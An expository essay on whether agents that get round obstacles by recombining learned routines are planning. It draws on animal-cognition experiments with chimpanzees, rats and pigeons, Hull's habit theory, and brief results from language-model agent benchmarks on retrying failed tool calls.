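# Whether recombining learned routines counts as adaptive replanning

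## What are a retry, a recombination and a search?

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings based on what it perceives, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. An agent's usual way to an outcome is often blocked, for example by a fallen tree, a door that will not open or an error from a program. Some agents keep doing what no longer works, while others reach the same outcome by another route. Observers tend to take the change of route as evidence that the agent cared about the outcome all along.

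The psychologist William James gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card placed over its poles, without moving around the edge, but Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet. The filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and will change his path as much as he must. James thought that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them was the mark of mind.

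A case in the same chapter complicates this idea. If acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that no mere trigger mechanism could do this, since the trigger of a gun's right barrel never fires the left. James reported the argument without endorsing it, and warned that blind mechanism can also produce useful results, as in digestion and plant growth. The spinal cord might simply have two wiping reflexes, with the second starting when the irritation persists. The frog would then work around the missing foot without anything in it representing the goal of clean skin.

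Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out its best move from the rules by minimax, a procedure that follows each possible move through the opponent's best replies. The other looks up its move for each position in a giant table. Only the minimax player seems driven by a goal, yet the two play identically, so watching ordinary games wouldn't tell them apart, though changing the rules would.

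So we can't tell from a successful detour alone what produced it. Separate words for what an agent does and how it comes to do it make it easier to say what else we would need to know.

### The terms

A *routine* is a learned piece of behaviour that runs as a unit. Braiding hair takes many small movements, but practice combines them into one motor routine (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023, *Navigation through the complex world*), which the braider can also use to make rope from string. An agent's *repertoire* is all the routines it has learned. A driver's might include the direct route from home to the office, the route from home to the school, and the route from the school to the office.

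A *stereotyped retry* repeats a failed attempt, or goes through a fixed list of fallbacks, regardless of what caused the failure. For example, during a power cut, someone whose lamp will not light might flick the switch again and then change the bulb. Trying again is often sensible, and it is not stereotyped if the decision to do so depends on the cause of the failure.

Current examples come from language-model agents, which are language models that act in steps through software tools and see the results. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on tool calls that were bound to fail. Among four candidate calls, the models gave the failing one a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the failed call and its error message were in the transcript. Most of the rise came from the wording of the failed call, which the models could now copy. The error message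 itself had little effect in either direction. Larger models can also repeat failed calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash often reissued a failed call with identical arguments.

*Recombination* means joining known routines in an order the agent has never carried out as a whole. When roadworks close the direct road to the office, the driver goes to the school and on from there, a route she has never driven in full although she knows every stretch. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues report a well-known animal case in *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984). They trained pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere, the birds pushed the box towards the banana, stopped, climbed and pecked. Cook and Fowler (2014) remark that the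 pigeons superficially appear to understand the box as a means to the banana, but Epstein and colleagues offered an account that doesn't require such understanding.

*Search* means comparing possible sequences of actions by their predicted results before acting. A traveller does this when comparing connections in a railway timetable to see which arrives sooner. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), describe how this can work in the brain. The agent predicts the immediate result of one action, then the result of the next action from there, and so on through each sequence. This takes time and memory, and errors build up as the sequences get longer.

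An alternative that takes less computation is to look up a *cached value*, a stored estimate of how good a situation is, learned from past reward and not recomputed when the world changes. For example, a diner returns to a restaurant because she has had many good evenings there, even though she has read that the cook has left. Daw and his co-authors explain that the estimate is a single number, not linked to the particular outcome that once justified it. Bad news about that outcome therefore does not change the number.

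An agent can both search and recombine, because search happens before it moves, and recombination describes how the sequence it then carries out relates to its past ones. A driver who compares two ways round the roadworks on a map and picks the one by the school has done both, while a driver who turns towards the school because that turning feels familiar has only recombined.

*Adaptive replanning* is a change in the course of action after a block that depends on both the goal and what is blocked. In the case of the dark lamp, it would mean looking out of the window, then going to the fuse box if the neighbours have light or finding a candle if they do not. Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, say that to change its behaviour at an obstructed path, an animal must detect the change, inhibit its current plan and select the next most appropriate course. Not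 every change requires all three steps. A familiar bridge in a new colour is a surprise, but the animal can still cross it as planned, unless the bridge is broken. Detecting a change and replanning can also happen at different times. Spiers and Gilbert describe a study in which London taxi drivers, navigating a virtual copy of the city, did not always report replanning at the moment they discovered a change.

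*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores a language-model agent's recovery according to what blocked it. An agent recovers from a passing fault by retrying and from a lasting one by taking another path to the result. If no other path exists, the correct recovery is to stop.

Finally, *consequentialist pursuit* is choosing actions for the outcome the agent expects them to bring. (This is different from the ethical theory called consequentialism, which concerns what makes actions right.) For example, a shopper on her way to buy milk turns back when she hears that the shop has sold out. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe an everyday failure of it, in which a driver who has moved house takes the turn to the old address. They add that habits do respond to surroundings. A person walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct intersection, because the intersection itself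 triggers the turn. An agent's response to a door is therefore weak evidence that it is acting to reach what lies behind it.

### Five rooms and four agents

A small example can show the difference between a retry, a recombination and a search. Five rooms, S, A, B, C and G, have two-way doors between S and A, A and G, S and B, B and A, and B and C.

```
S ------- A ------- G  (food)
 \       /
  \     /
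   \   /
     B ------- C
```

An agent starts in S. It has learned to go S→A→G for food, and on other days it learned three single moves: S→B, B→A and C→B. It has never gone from S to G by way of B. Four different agents could have this history.

When the *repeater* is in S, it always sets off on S→A→G. If the door to A does not open, it pushes again.

The *list agent* has a fixed list of two items. It runs S→A→G, and if a door stops it in S, it runs S→B. After that the list is empty and the agent stands still.

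The *cached-value agent* has a stored number for each room. G has the highest, then A, then S and B, then C, because past experience has passed value back from the food to the rooms that led towards it. The agent always enters the neighbouring room with the highest number among those whose doors are open. It never looks more than one move ahead. The simulated agents in the mazes of *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) choose in much the same way, by examining the value of each adjacent location.

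The *searcher* has a correct map showing the rooms, the locked doors and the food. Before moving, it follows the possible paths on the map and picks the shortest one to the food. If no path reaches the food, it stays where it is.

On an ordinary day all four go S→A→G, so an observer can't tell them apart. Three tests change the setup. In Test 1 the door between S and A is locked. In Test 2 every door is open, but the food has been moved to C. The agent saw the move before starting from S, and it can't see C from there. In Test 3 the food is back at G, and the agent has seen that both doors into A from its side, S–A and B–A, are locked. The stored numbers stay fixed throughout.

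| Agent | Test 1: S–A locked, food at G | Test 2: all doors open, food at C | Test 3: S–A and B–A locked, food at G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | Pushes at the door to A | Goes to A and on to the empty G | Pushes at the door to A |
| List agent | Tries the door to A, goes to B, stops | Goes to A and on to the empty G | Tries the door to A, goes to B, stops |
| Cached-value agent | Takes S→B→A→G and eats | Goes to A and on to the empty G | Shuttles between S and B |
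| Searcher | Takes S→B→A→G and eats | Takes S→B→C and eats | Does not set out |

### What separates the agents

In Test 1 the list agent stops in B, one open door from A, because its list doesn't include a move for B. The cached-value agent goes to B only because no other room is open to it. It then moves to A, which is next door and has a high number, and from there to G. The searcher takes the same path after tracing it on the map and finding that it leads to food. For both of these agents, S→B→A→G is a recombination because it joins two single moves to the second half of a route they used to take from S.

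Behavioural scoring puts these two agents in the same class. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues broke a tool that a language-model agent needed, offered the agent an alternative, and sorted the responses into replacing the tool, altering the approach, retrying, refusing and other behaviour.

Retries made up 0.7 per cent of responses for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Counting retries separates agents that persist from agents that switch, but an agent could switch because it compared routes or because it followed a rule as simple as the cached-value agent's.

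The cached-value agent's success also depends on the floor plan. Russek and colleagues note that learners which rely on cached values generally cannot adjust to a blocked passage without fresh experience of the way round it. Mugan and colleagues give trying to go through blocked paths as a typical fault of cached habits. The agent in the five rooms succeeds because the locked door is right in front of it when it chooses, and because the cached values rise again after one move. If the block had been several rooms further on, the values at the start would still have led the agent towards it.

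Test 2 moves the food to C and leaves the doors unchanged. The cached-value agent has seen the food in C, but seeing it there did not change its cached values, so it walks to A as before. The searcher goes to C, using a move, B→C, that it has never practised in that direction but can plan because its map shows a two-way door. Search can therefore lead outside the repertoire as well as rearrange what is in it. C must be out of sight at the start, because an animal needs no map to approach food it can see. Psychologists more often use *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the reward worthless after training, rather than move it, and watch whether the action that earned it stops. Both methods test whether an agent takes the outcome into account, because only such an agent will drop the old action when it no longer earns a reward worth having.

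In Test 3, the cached-value agent can only go from S to B. From B it can go back to S or on to C, and it keeps returning to S because S has the higher cached value. It responds correctly to the open doors at every step, but the resulting loop looks much like the repeater's pushing. The same rule that produced a new, successful route in Test 1 produces endless retrying here. If the agent revised its values as it went, those for S and B would fall with each failed pass and it would eventually enter C, but it would still not have worked out that G is unreachable. The searcher works this out before taking a step and stays put, which Zhu and colleagues' scoring counts as a success.

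The tests leave two questions open. The first is where to draw the line between agents. Test 1 separates the agents that recombine from the two that do not, while Tests 2 and 3 separate the searcher from all the others, including the cached-value agent. Real agents may not divide so neatly. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, treat habitual and goal-directed control as the two ends of what is likely a spectrum. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, rats and people navigating around shifting obstructions moved most like artificial agents that store a map of which places tend to follow which. Such a map is something between a cached value and a full search. The people also showed some features of tree search. An agent may instead search over whole routines rather than single moves, and Mugan and colleagues expect the behaviour of such an agent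 to look very similar to that of one releasing the same routines from habit.

Which difference matters may depend on the purpose. Locking S–A to keep the agent away from the food will fail with both the cached-value agent and the searcher, while moving the food to draw the agent away from G will work only with the searcher. If overcoming an obstacle is supposed to show that an agent wants something, we have to decide whether the detour in Test 1 is enough or whether the agent must also change course when the food is moved.

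## How do animals get round a block using behaviour they already have?

Psychologists have put obstacles between animals and food for more than a century. In the best-known experiments, Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees at a Prussian Academy of Science research station on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Köhler (1925) remarked that people start to call an animal intelligent when it goes round something blocking the obvious way to what it wants, not when it goes straight there. He therefore blocked the direct path to some fruit, left a roundabout one open and usually kept everything the animal needed in plain view.

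### Köhler's chimpanzees

In January 1914 Köhler shut six young chimpanzees in a room with smooth walls, nailed a banana to the roof in one corner and left a wooden box about two and a half metres from it. All six jumped for the fruit and missed. One of them, Sultan, gave up and paced about, then stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the corner, climbed on and tore the banana down with a leap. He took his first bite about five minutes after Köhler put up the fruit, but only a few seconds after pausing at the box.

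Köhler identified what he called insight by the form of an animal's movement. An animal showed insight if it produced "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field". He contrasted this with a theory in which the animal makes many separate movements at random, a few of them happen to add up to a solution, and the success makes that series easier to repeat. When his hens saw food through a wire fence, they rushed back and forth in front of it. If a rush happened to bring a hen near the end of the fence, she might suddenly run round it in a single unbroken curve. Köhler thought no careful observer could confuse this curve, which he considered a solution, with the chance movements before it.

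An animal could also find a solution, lose it and find it again. Koko, a male about three years old, met the problem on his third day at the station. He jumped at the fruit, tried to lasso it with his rope, and gently pushed the box a few times while looking at the fruit. When Köhler added a piece of orange, Koko dragged the box about three metres, climbed it and took the fruit. Minutes later Köhler hung the fruit further along the wall. Koko dragged the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short, seemed puzzled, and then knocked it about in a rage. In later tests he tried almost everything except the box, which he stared at and sometimes attacked. Nineteen days after his first success he dragged it under the fruit again, and from then on he kept the solution.

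About an hour before that first test, Koko had pushed the box about and sat on it in play, so he had already performed the separate actions, though not to get fruit. The other apes' histories are less clear. Cook and Fowler note in *"Insight" in pigeons* that little was known about the chimpanzees' earlier experience with boxes. Sultan may have combined old routines for the first time that day, or done something similar before he came to the station.

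### What does a detour task measure?

Köhler's fence tests were detour tasks, now a standard method in which an animal sees a reward behind a barrier and has to walk or reach around it. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 127 studies on at least 96 species and find little agreement on what an animal needs to succeed. Self-restraint, experience with barriers and route planning can all affect the result, and a single score does not show which of them affected it.

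Restraint (researchers call it inhibition) matters because food in view draws an animal straight towards it. One of Köhler's dogs ran smoothly round a wire fence when he threw food far beyond it. When he dropped the food just behind the wire, she pushed at the fence with her nose and stayed where she was. Cats, mice, dogs, chickens and human infants have all done better with an opaque barrier than with a transparent one of much the same shape. So an animal that keeps bumping into a clear barrier, in what looks like a stereotyped retry, may know the way round and lack only the restraint to use it.

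Alternatively, the animal may not understand transparent barriers, which are rare in nature. It needs practice to learn that it cannot pass through something it can see through. Researchers often deal with this by training the animal first. In the cylinder task, which one team gave to 36 species, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube and is then given a transparent tube of the same size. It knows the solution, but it must also treat the two tubes as the same problem.

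Experiments on marmosets with brain lesions suggest that restraint is a separate ability from transferring a learned routine to a new box. Marmosets with orbitofrontal damage did badly with a transparent box, but overcame this after long practice with an opaque one. Those with lateral prefrontal damage had trouble applying what they had learned on the opaque box to the transparent one. Two animals can therefore get the same low score for different reasons. A high score is also ambiguous, because many species improve over repeated trials and may end up following a learned rule such as "go to the side".

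Other versions of the task hide the food once the animal sets off, so that it has to choose a route without seeing the goal. Octopuses that had seen food through a barrier entered an opaque corridor and picked the correct exit about three times in four. Chicks turned their backs on the goal and chose among four compartments, two of which led to it. In a robotic copy of the chick experiment, 22 of 24 robots showed the same apparent planning, choosing a correct compartment without a map or any stored position of the goal. They relied on feedback from their sensors and on the shape of the walls. Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that success does not require a representation of the hidden goal, which leaves open whether chicks use one.

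### Maier's rats

Detour scores are hard to interpret partly because experimenters seldom know everything an animal has learned beforehand. Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, designed his experiments to control for this. *Principles of Animal Psychology* (Maier and Schneirla, 1935) describes how rats first spent several days exploring a room with a table in it. A wire fence cut off one corner of the table. Maier then connected that corner by a raised path to a second table, from which three more paths led to three stands that a rat could climb like ladders.

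Each rat learned to use one of these stands. Maier put the rat at the foot, encouraged it to climb and guided it along the paths to food in the fenced corner. After the rat had made two more trips unaided, he put it on the first table, with the food just behind the wire. The rat knew from exploring how to get down to the floor and across the room, and it knew from training how to get from one stand to the food, but it had never combined the two journeys.

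A typical rat struggled at the wire, ran between the wire and the edges of the table, climbed down to the floor, went directly to the stand it had used before and followed the path to the food. Rats that had learned different stands arrived by different routes. When Maier left out the trips to the food, or set up the same apparatus in a room the rats had not explored, the rats failed. The successful rats had recombined things they had already learned, and Maier knew exactly which ones.

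Maier used *reasoning* to mean joining experiences that had occurred separately, and *learning* to mean joining only experiences that had followed one another. *A Further Analysis of Reasoning in Rats*, by Maier and Curtis, likewise describes tests in which the animal must construct a roundabout route from parts of separate experiences. To measure reasoning and learning, Maier connected three tables, A, B and C, by paths and put up screens so that a rat could not see the food from elsewhere. After exploring everything, the rat ate on one table, say B, and Maier carried it to another, say A. A rat that guessed would return to B half the time. Maier therefore calculated the reasoning score, R, by subtracting wrong runs from right ones and dividing by the number of tests, which gives a guessing rat a score of zero.

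On the next day the rat repeated the same journey several times. Now both reasoning and the habit left by the earlier runs, L, would lead it from A to B, so this test measured R + L. Then Maier fed the rat on C and started it from A again. The habit pointed to B and the recent meal pointed to C, so the test measured R − L. Intact rats scored 89.1 per cent when the two agreed and 70.1 per cent when they conflicted, from which each can be calculated:

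R = (89.1 + 70.1) / 2 = 79.6

L = (89.1 − 70.1) / 2 = 9.5

The simple test of R had given 80.7 per cent, very close to the calculated value. The directly measured R fell to 43.2 per cent in rats that had lost 11 to 17 per cent of their cortex and to 8.3 per cent in rats that had lost 18 to 24 per cent, but L did not decline steadily. Maier and Schneirla took this difference as evidence for two separate abilities. They also cite a study by Campbell in which rats' scores on two ordinary mazes correlated at 0.55 with each other, but at −0.37 and −0.22 with the reasoning test.

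The subtraction works less well for the rats with the most damage. If they had lost R and kept L, they should have followed the previous day's habit to the wrong table and scored below zero, but the two most damaged groups scored 18.8 and 3.8 per cent. Maier and Schneirla attribute this mismatch to chance. L was also small from the start, as expected after only a few runs, so the experiment does not show how well recombination would work against a strong habit.

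### Eleven pigeons and a banana

Maier and Schneirla doubted that birds could get round a block in this way. They knew of a crow that eventually removed a stone blocking a door, but it had also attacked nearby stones that weren't in the way. Nearly fifty years later, Epstein and colleagues chose pigeons for the box-and-banana problem. Pigeons don't normally push objects or climb on them to reach other things, so the experimenters could decide which routines each bird learned.

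In the full training, each bird earned grain for the two routines, pushing towards the green spot and climbing to peck the toy banana. The three fastest solvers took between one and eight weeks to learn to push towards the spot. Pushing without the spot earned nothing, so the birds stopped doing it, a process psychologists call extinction. Each bird also spent time alone with the banana out of reach until the bird no longer jumped or flew at it.

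For the test, the experimenters hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor near the edge of the chamber and put the box somewhere else. There was no green spot. The eleven birds had six different histories or outcomes:

| Birds | What they had learned | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | To push towards a target, to climb and peck, and not to jump | Solved it in 49, 67 and 101 seconds |
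| 1 | The same | Solved it after 24 minutes, just under 4 minutes after the experimenters dimmed the film lights |
| 1 | To push towards a target and to climb and peck, but it still jumped | Jumped and flew at the banana, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| 2 | To climb and peck, and to push without a target | Pushed the box over much of the floor; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
| 2 | To climb and peck, but not to push | Never pushed the box |
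| 2 | To peck but not to climb | Stretched towards the banana and did not reach it in 10 minutes |

The three fast birds began by stretching towards the banana and looking back and forth between it and the box. Then each rather suddenly started to push, keeping the banana in sight and correcting the path of the box. None had ever earned grain by pushing the box towards the banana, and the spot that used to guide their pushing was absent. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the performance was new. By contrast, the one successful bird in the group that pushed without a target seems to have pushed the box around until the box happened to reach a suitable place.

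The birds' success at the first attempt was important to the claim. Pastore, a critic, pointed to his own earlier work with a canary. Epstein (1984) replied in *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving* that the canary had needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into position. Unlike the pigeons, which had practised only the parts of the sequence, the canary had learned the whole sequence by practising it.

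### Three routines, then four

In these first experiments, climbing and pecking formed one routine because the birds had learned them together with the box under the banana. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, Epstein (1985) trained them separately. One pigeon learned to push a box towards the spot, to climb onto a box with no banana present, and to peck a banana within its reach. The training took 28 hours over 11 weeks. The bird had never seen a box under the banana.

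The pigeon solved the problem in about a minute, but much less smoothly than the earlier birds. The box reached the banana at about 34 seconds, but the pigeon went on nudging it back and forth, hardly looking up, and started to climb at 50 seconds. Once on top, it faced away from the banana, made a preening movement, stumbled and flapped its wings. It pecked the banana only when it had turned far enough to face it, nearly ten seconds after it began to climb. Epstein denied that the bird had climbed in order to peck. By Köhler's criterion this was not insight, although the bird was faster than two of the three that seemed to show it.

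Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, added a door to the box-and-banana problem. Another pigeon learned separately to open a clear door, push the box towards a target, climb onto the box, and peck the banana. In the test, the box stood behind the closed door and the banana hung on the other side of the chamber. The bird opened the door soon after the start, but kept pecking at it after it was fully open. At 107 seconds it began to push the box out. Halfway across, it stopped, climbed onto the box and stretched towards the banana, which was out of reach. It got down, pecked the door again, and climbed the box a second time in the same place. It then pushed the box on, overshot, pushed it back, and climbed up and pecked the banana after 237 seconds.

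This was Epstein's only attempt with four routines. He argued that a success counts even if other pigeons fail. That is true if the question is whether a pigeon can combine four routines without having practised the whole sequence, but one bird cannot show how often pigeons will do so. Epstein also pointed out that the box could easily have become trapped behind the open door.

### What did the animals need to have learned?

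Cook and Fowler discovered by accident, when they repeated the one-box test, that knowing each movement was not enough to solve it. Their first pigeon had learned to push a wooden box onto a black dot, but it got grain as soon as the box touched the dot, and they had not extinguished its pushing when the dot was missing. In the test it pushed the box around the arena for twenty minutes, often close to the banana, and never completed the sequence. Cook and Fowler then added periods without the dot or any reward, and made the bird wait two seconds for its grain after reaching the dot. After six such sessions it would push the box to the dot and stop. In its next test it solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box nearer to the banana. A second bird, which had this revised training before its first test, took 166 seconds.

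So the useful routine was pushing a box *to* something and stopping there. The two pigeons that pushed aimlessly in 1984 fit this, as does a study by Luciano (1991), which Cook and Fowler describe. Two of Luciano's pigeons learned to push the box away from a goal, and they failed the test. But the comparison birds failed too, so that result is weak evidence on its own.

Rats show the same need to have learned every part. Neves Filho, Stella and colleagues (2015), in *Insight in the white rat*, taught two rats both to dig through wood shavings and to climb stairs. To reach food in the test, the rats had to dig for a hidden tunnel and then climb the stairs it led to, and both did so in under three minutes. Four rats that had learned only to dig or only to climb failed. After brief training in the missing routine, only one of these four succeeded, and in a different manner from the first two.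 Success may depend on how well an animal has practised each routine, or on whether it learned them over the same period, but the experiment had too few animals to separate these explanations.

Chimpanzees also needed to learn the component skills. Maier and Schneirla report experiments by Bingham in which chimpanzees that knew boxes from other situations readily moved one under hanging food. They also stacked boxes the first time they needed to, but their stacks improved with practice. Apparently they had to learn how to place one box on another so that it stayed there.

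The order of the routines and their targets were new in all these solutions, but none of the birds had to invent a new movement. The fast pigeons of 1984 had pushed before, but towards a green spot, and had climbed before, but onto a box that was already in place. They moved straight from one routine to the other in a setting that combined features of both. The three-routine bird also had to get from climbing to pecking.

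### Did the pigeons know what the box was for?

Cook and Fowler tested whether pigeons understand the box as a means to the banana by offering them a choice between two blue boxes of equal size. One had a flat top, while the other had a funnel and blunt metal points on top that kept a pigeon from standing on it properly. Two birds learned to push both boxes to the dot equally well, and practised standing on other boxes. In the test, both boxes were the same distance from the banana. A bird that understood the box as a means to the banana should have pushed the flat one and ignored the other.

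Neither did so consistently. The first pigeon, which had solved the one-box problem earlier, moved both boxes in two tests and never reached the banana. In its first test it pushed the useless box 138 centimetres and the flat one 108. The second pigeon reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but in the second test it moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the flat one only 183. With the flat box alone, it took 24 seconds, and 92 per cent of the box's movements brought it nearer to the banana. With both boxes present, between 53 and 75 per cent of the flat box's movements did. A third bird did little with either box.

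The birds could tell the boxes apart by sight, because the second pigeon later learned within one session to push only the useless box, the one with the points, for grain. But they had never stood on the flat blue box, and Cook and Fowler accept that practice on it might have led them to choose it. They reply that a bird which understood the use of a box would not need this practice. That is a fair argument against the idea that pigeons can see at a glance what will support them. It is weaker evidence that their pushing had no aim, since they pushed a single box quite directly to the banana. The birds took account of where the box had to go but ignored whether it would hold them there. An agent that compared the results of pushing each box before moving would have left the one with the points alone.

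### How much did the goal matter?

The banana guided the pigeons' pushing only if pecking it had earned them grain. In a small pilot study that Epstein describes in his 1985 paper, two birds learned to push the box to the spot. They did not push it towards the banana when first tested, but did after learning to peck the banana for grain. Neither climbed onto the box, since neither had learned to.

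The kind of reward also affects whether animals combine routines. Neves Filho, Assaz and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Behavioral Repertoires with Different Consequences Hinders the Interconnection of These Repertoires*, taught six pigeons one routine of pushing a box towards a light and another of climbing on a box and pecking a target. Two birds earned food for both routines and solved the combined problem at the first test. The other four earned food for pushing and water for climbing and pecking, and none solved it at first. After retraining with food for both, two of the four succeeded.

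Different rewards may have kept the routines apart, so that finishing one did not lead into the other. Alternatively, the birds may have wanted water less than food and so had less reason to reach the target, which would mean they were responding to the outcome after all. Varying how thirsty they were would help to decide between these explanations. Outcome devaluation would be a similar test for the earlier pigeons, but neither Epstein nor Cook and Fowler made the grain worthless before the test. Their birds got nothing for pecking a toy that had once brought grain, but it remains unknown whether they would have pushed the box if they no longer wanted grain.

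The rat experiments come closer to an answer because they changed where the food was. In one of Maier's mazes, seven rats explored every path and then learned to run from a starting table to food on another. Maier moved the food to a third table, put each rat there to eat, and returned it to the start. Four rats went directly to the new place, although they had never run there for food. The other three followed their old habit and went to the old place first, then directly to the new one. All seven took the direct route on the second run.

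Rats also took account of where the block was. Tolman and Honzik (1930), whose experiment Maier and Schneirla recount, gave rats three routes to food. The two shortest routes shared a final stretch. When a block before that stretch closed only the shortest route, most rats took the second. When a block on the shared stretch closed both, 21 of 25 rats went to the longest route in their first test after meeting it, although they normally preferred the second. Rats following a fixed list of fallbacks would have taken the second route in both cases. As far as behaviour can show, this is adaptive replanning as defined earlier.

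Repetition can make an animal less responsive to such changes. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how the psychologist Edward Thorndike had chickens take the same detour about 75 to 80 times and then opened a shortcut, which they tended to ignore. Dogs also often keep using a detour they have practised. After about four weeks of work with boxes, Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan dragged one to the bars of his cage when the fruit lay on the ground outside, where extra height was useless. Köhler never saw a chimpanzee do this when it first encountered fruit beyond the bars. Such errors appeared only after an animal had repeated a real solution many times.

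## Can routines combine in new ways without a plan?

Maier thought that learned associations could not explain how a rat joined two separate journeys. Clark Hull, an American psychologist, tried to show that they could. Gondra (2009) traces the attempt to January 1925, when Hull heard a lecture by the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka and decided to answer the Gestalt school's criticism of behaviourism. If Hull was right, an animal can find a new way round a block without comparing routes in advance.

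### A family of habits

In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, Hull (1934) began with two patterns of learned behaviour. In one, a single stimulus prompts several responses, which compete because the animal can carry out only one at a time. In the other, several stimuli prompt the same response. Together, these patterns form a *habit-family hierarchy*, a set of routines that start from the same situation and end in the same response, such as eating.

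Hull's example is a walker who meets a pool of water on a footpath. The walker can go around it to the left or right, and both detours lead back to the path. The detours form a family because they share a beginning and an end, and a hierarchy if one is a stronger habit than the other. The shorter detour is usually the stronger habit, because a reward strengthens an action more when it follows sooner.

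Suppose the walker's habit of taking the left-hand detour is the stronger one, but a fallen tree now blocks that way. The sight of the pool prompts both detours, and he sets off to the left. The tree stops him, and this failure weakens his tendency to go left. Once that tendency is weaker than his tendency to go right, he goes right and reaches the path. He takes the right bank because it was his next strongest habit, without having to work out where it leads.

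So far the walker is much like the list agent in the five rooms, since he works down a ranking of routines he already knows in full. To explain recombination, Hull also had to show how an animal could learn a routine in one place and then use it in another where it had never tried it.

### How the end of a route affects its beginning

Unlike chewing, salivating is a part of eating that a rat can do before it reaches the food. It doesn't interfere with running, so with practice the rat comes to salivate from the start of the route. Hull called such a response a *fractional anticipatory goal reaction*. The response produces a sensation, which becomes a cue for each step because it is present on every successful run. All the routes in a family end in eating, so the same sensation comes to prompt the first step of each route. Hull suspected that many less visible reactions have the same effect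 as salivation.

Learning could pass from one route to another this way. Suppose the sensation prompts a short route with a strength of 8 and a long one with a strength of 4. The rat is now in a new place, where the same movements lead to food, and it happens to take the long route on its first few runs. The new starting point soon triggers the anticipatory reaction. The resulting sensation prompts the short route more strongly than the long one, so the rat takes a short route that it has never run in this place.

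Hull assumed that rats bring a large stock of such routes to any maze, because they have run about in open space since they were young. He suggested raising some rats in the dark in a hammock, with their legs on a small treadmill, so that they moved without getting anywhere. If he was right, these rats would show less transfer between routes.

Practice on the long route can tip the balance the other way. In a maze built by the psychologist Valentine, rats first had to pass a closed door, enter a dead end and come back, by which time the door was open and they could get to the food. Later Valentine left the door open throughout. Hull used made-up strengths to show what should happen at that point:

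| What the rat has been through | Long route | Short route | Route it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few runs on the long route | 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 8 | Short |
| Moderate practice, with some failures at the closed door | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Short |
| Long practice, with many failures at the door | 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 7 | 8 − 4 = 4 | Long |
| The same long practice, then a loud buzzer | 7 − 2 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Short |

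The last row relies on the finding, from experiments on conditioned reflexes, that a sudden disturbance weakens an active habit but also briefly releases one that failure has suppressed. Valentine's rats did keep to the long route for a long time before they all changed to the short one, while rats in two similar experiments took the short route as soon as they could. Hull could fit both results by choosing different strengths, so neither is much of a test.

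In the second part of the paper, Hull applied the idea to Maier's rats. A place partway along a route can act as a lesser goal with its own anticipatory reaction. The far end of a known path can then weakly attract a rat to another path that leads there. Hull also addressed Tolman and Honzik's experiment, in which rats that met a block on a stretch shared by two routes avoided both. He proposed that failure on one route also weakened the rat's tendency to take the other. But the third route led to the same food, so his explanation needs an extra assumption about why that route was not weakened too. No such assumption is needed if the rats had a map of the three routes. The shared stretch might count as a lesser goal that only the first two routes had in common, though Hull did not work this out.

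### Why an animal repeats itself and then changes

In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, Hull (1937) set out these ideas like a geometry, with definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems. He opened with a list of facts that had led people to credit animals with minds. The first two were that organisms which meet an obstacle often keep repeating the same wrong attempt, and that they vary their reactions spontaneously.

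Hull derived both from the rule that a reaction weakens when it fails to bring its usual reward, and that some of this weakening spreads to other reactions. Suppose a situation prompts a wrong reaction with a strength of 10 and a right one with a strength of 6, and each failure takes 2 from the wrong one and 0.5 from the right one. After three failures, the strengths are 4 and 4.5. The animal has repeated its mistake twice, and it switches to the right reaction on the fourth attempt, although its surroundings haven't changed.

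If the right reaction starts at 1 instead of 6, the first two failures extinguish it. The animal then repeats the wrong reaction until that is extinguished too, and gives up even though the solution is still in its repertoire. Hull noted that nobody had yet tested this prediction.

On this account, the same animal repeats and varies its actions by the same rule, and the number of failures before it changes course depends on how strong its first habit was. If a rat pushes at a door ten times and then turns away, an observer can infer something about the rat's training, but not whether it understood that the door was locked.

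A later theorem covers obstacles directly. If an animal has two routines for reaching the same reward and something blocks the stronger one, it will switch to the other, a behavior Hull called striving.

### The pigeon's solution in two principles

Robert Epstein, whose pigeons pushed a box under a toy banana, also explained new behaviour without planning. In *Skinner, Creativity, and the Problem of Spontaneous Behavior*, Epstein (1991) relied on two main principles besides ordinary reward and extinction. In *resurgence*, an animal returns to behaviour that worked earlier when its more recently successful behaviour stops working. In *automatic chaining*, an animal's action changes the scene in a way that prompts its next action. Even turning its head can do this by changing what it sees.

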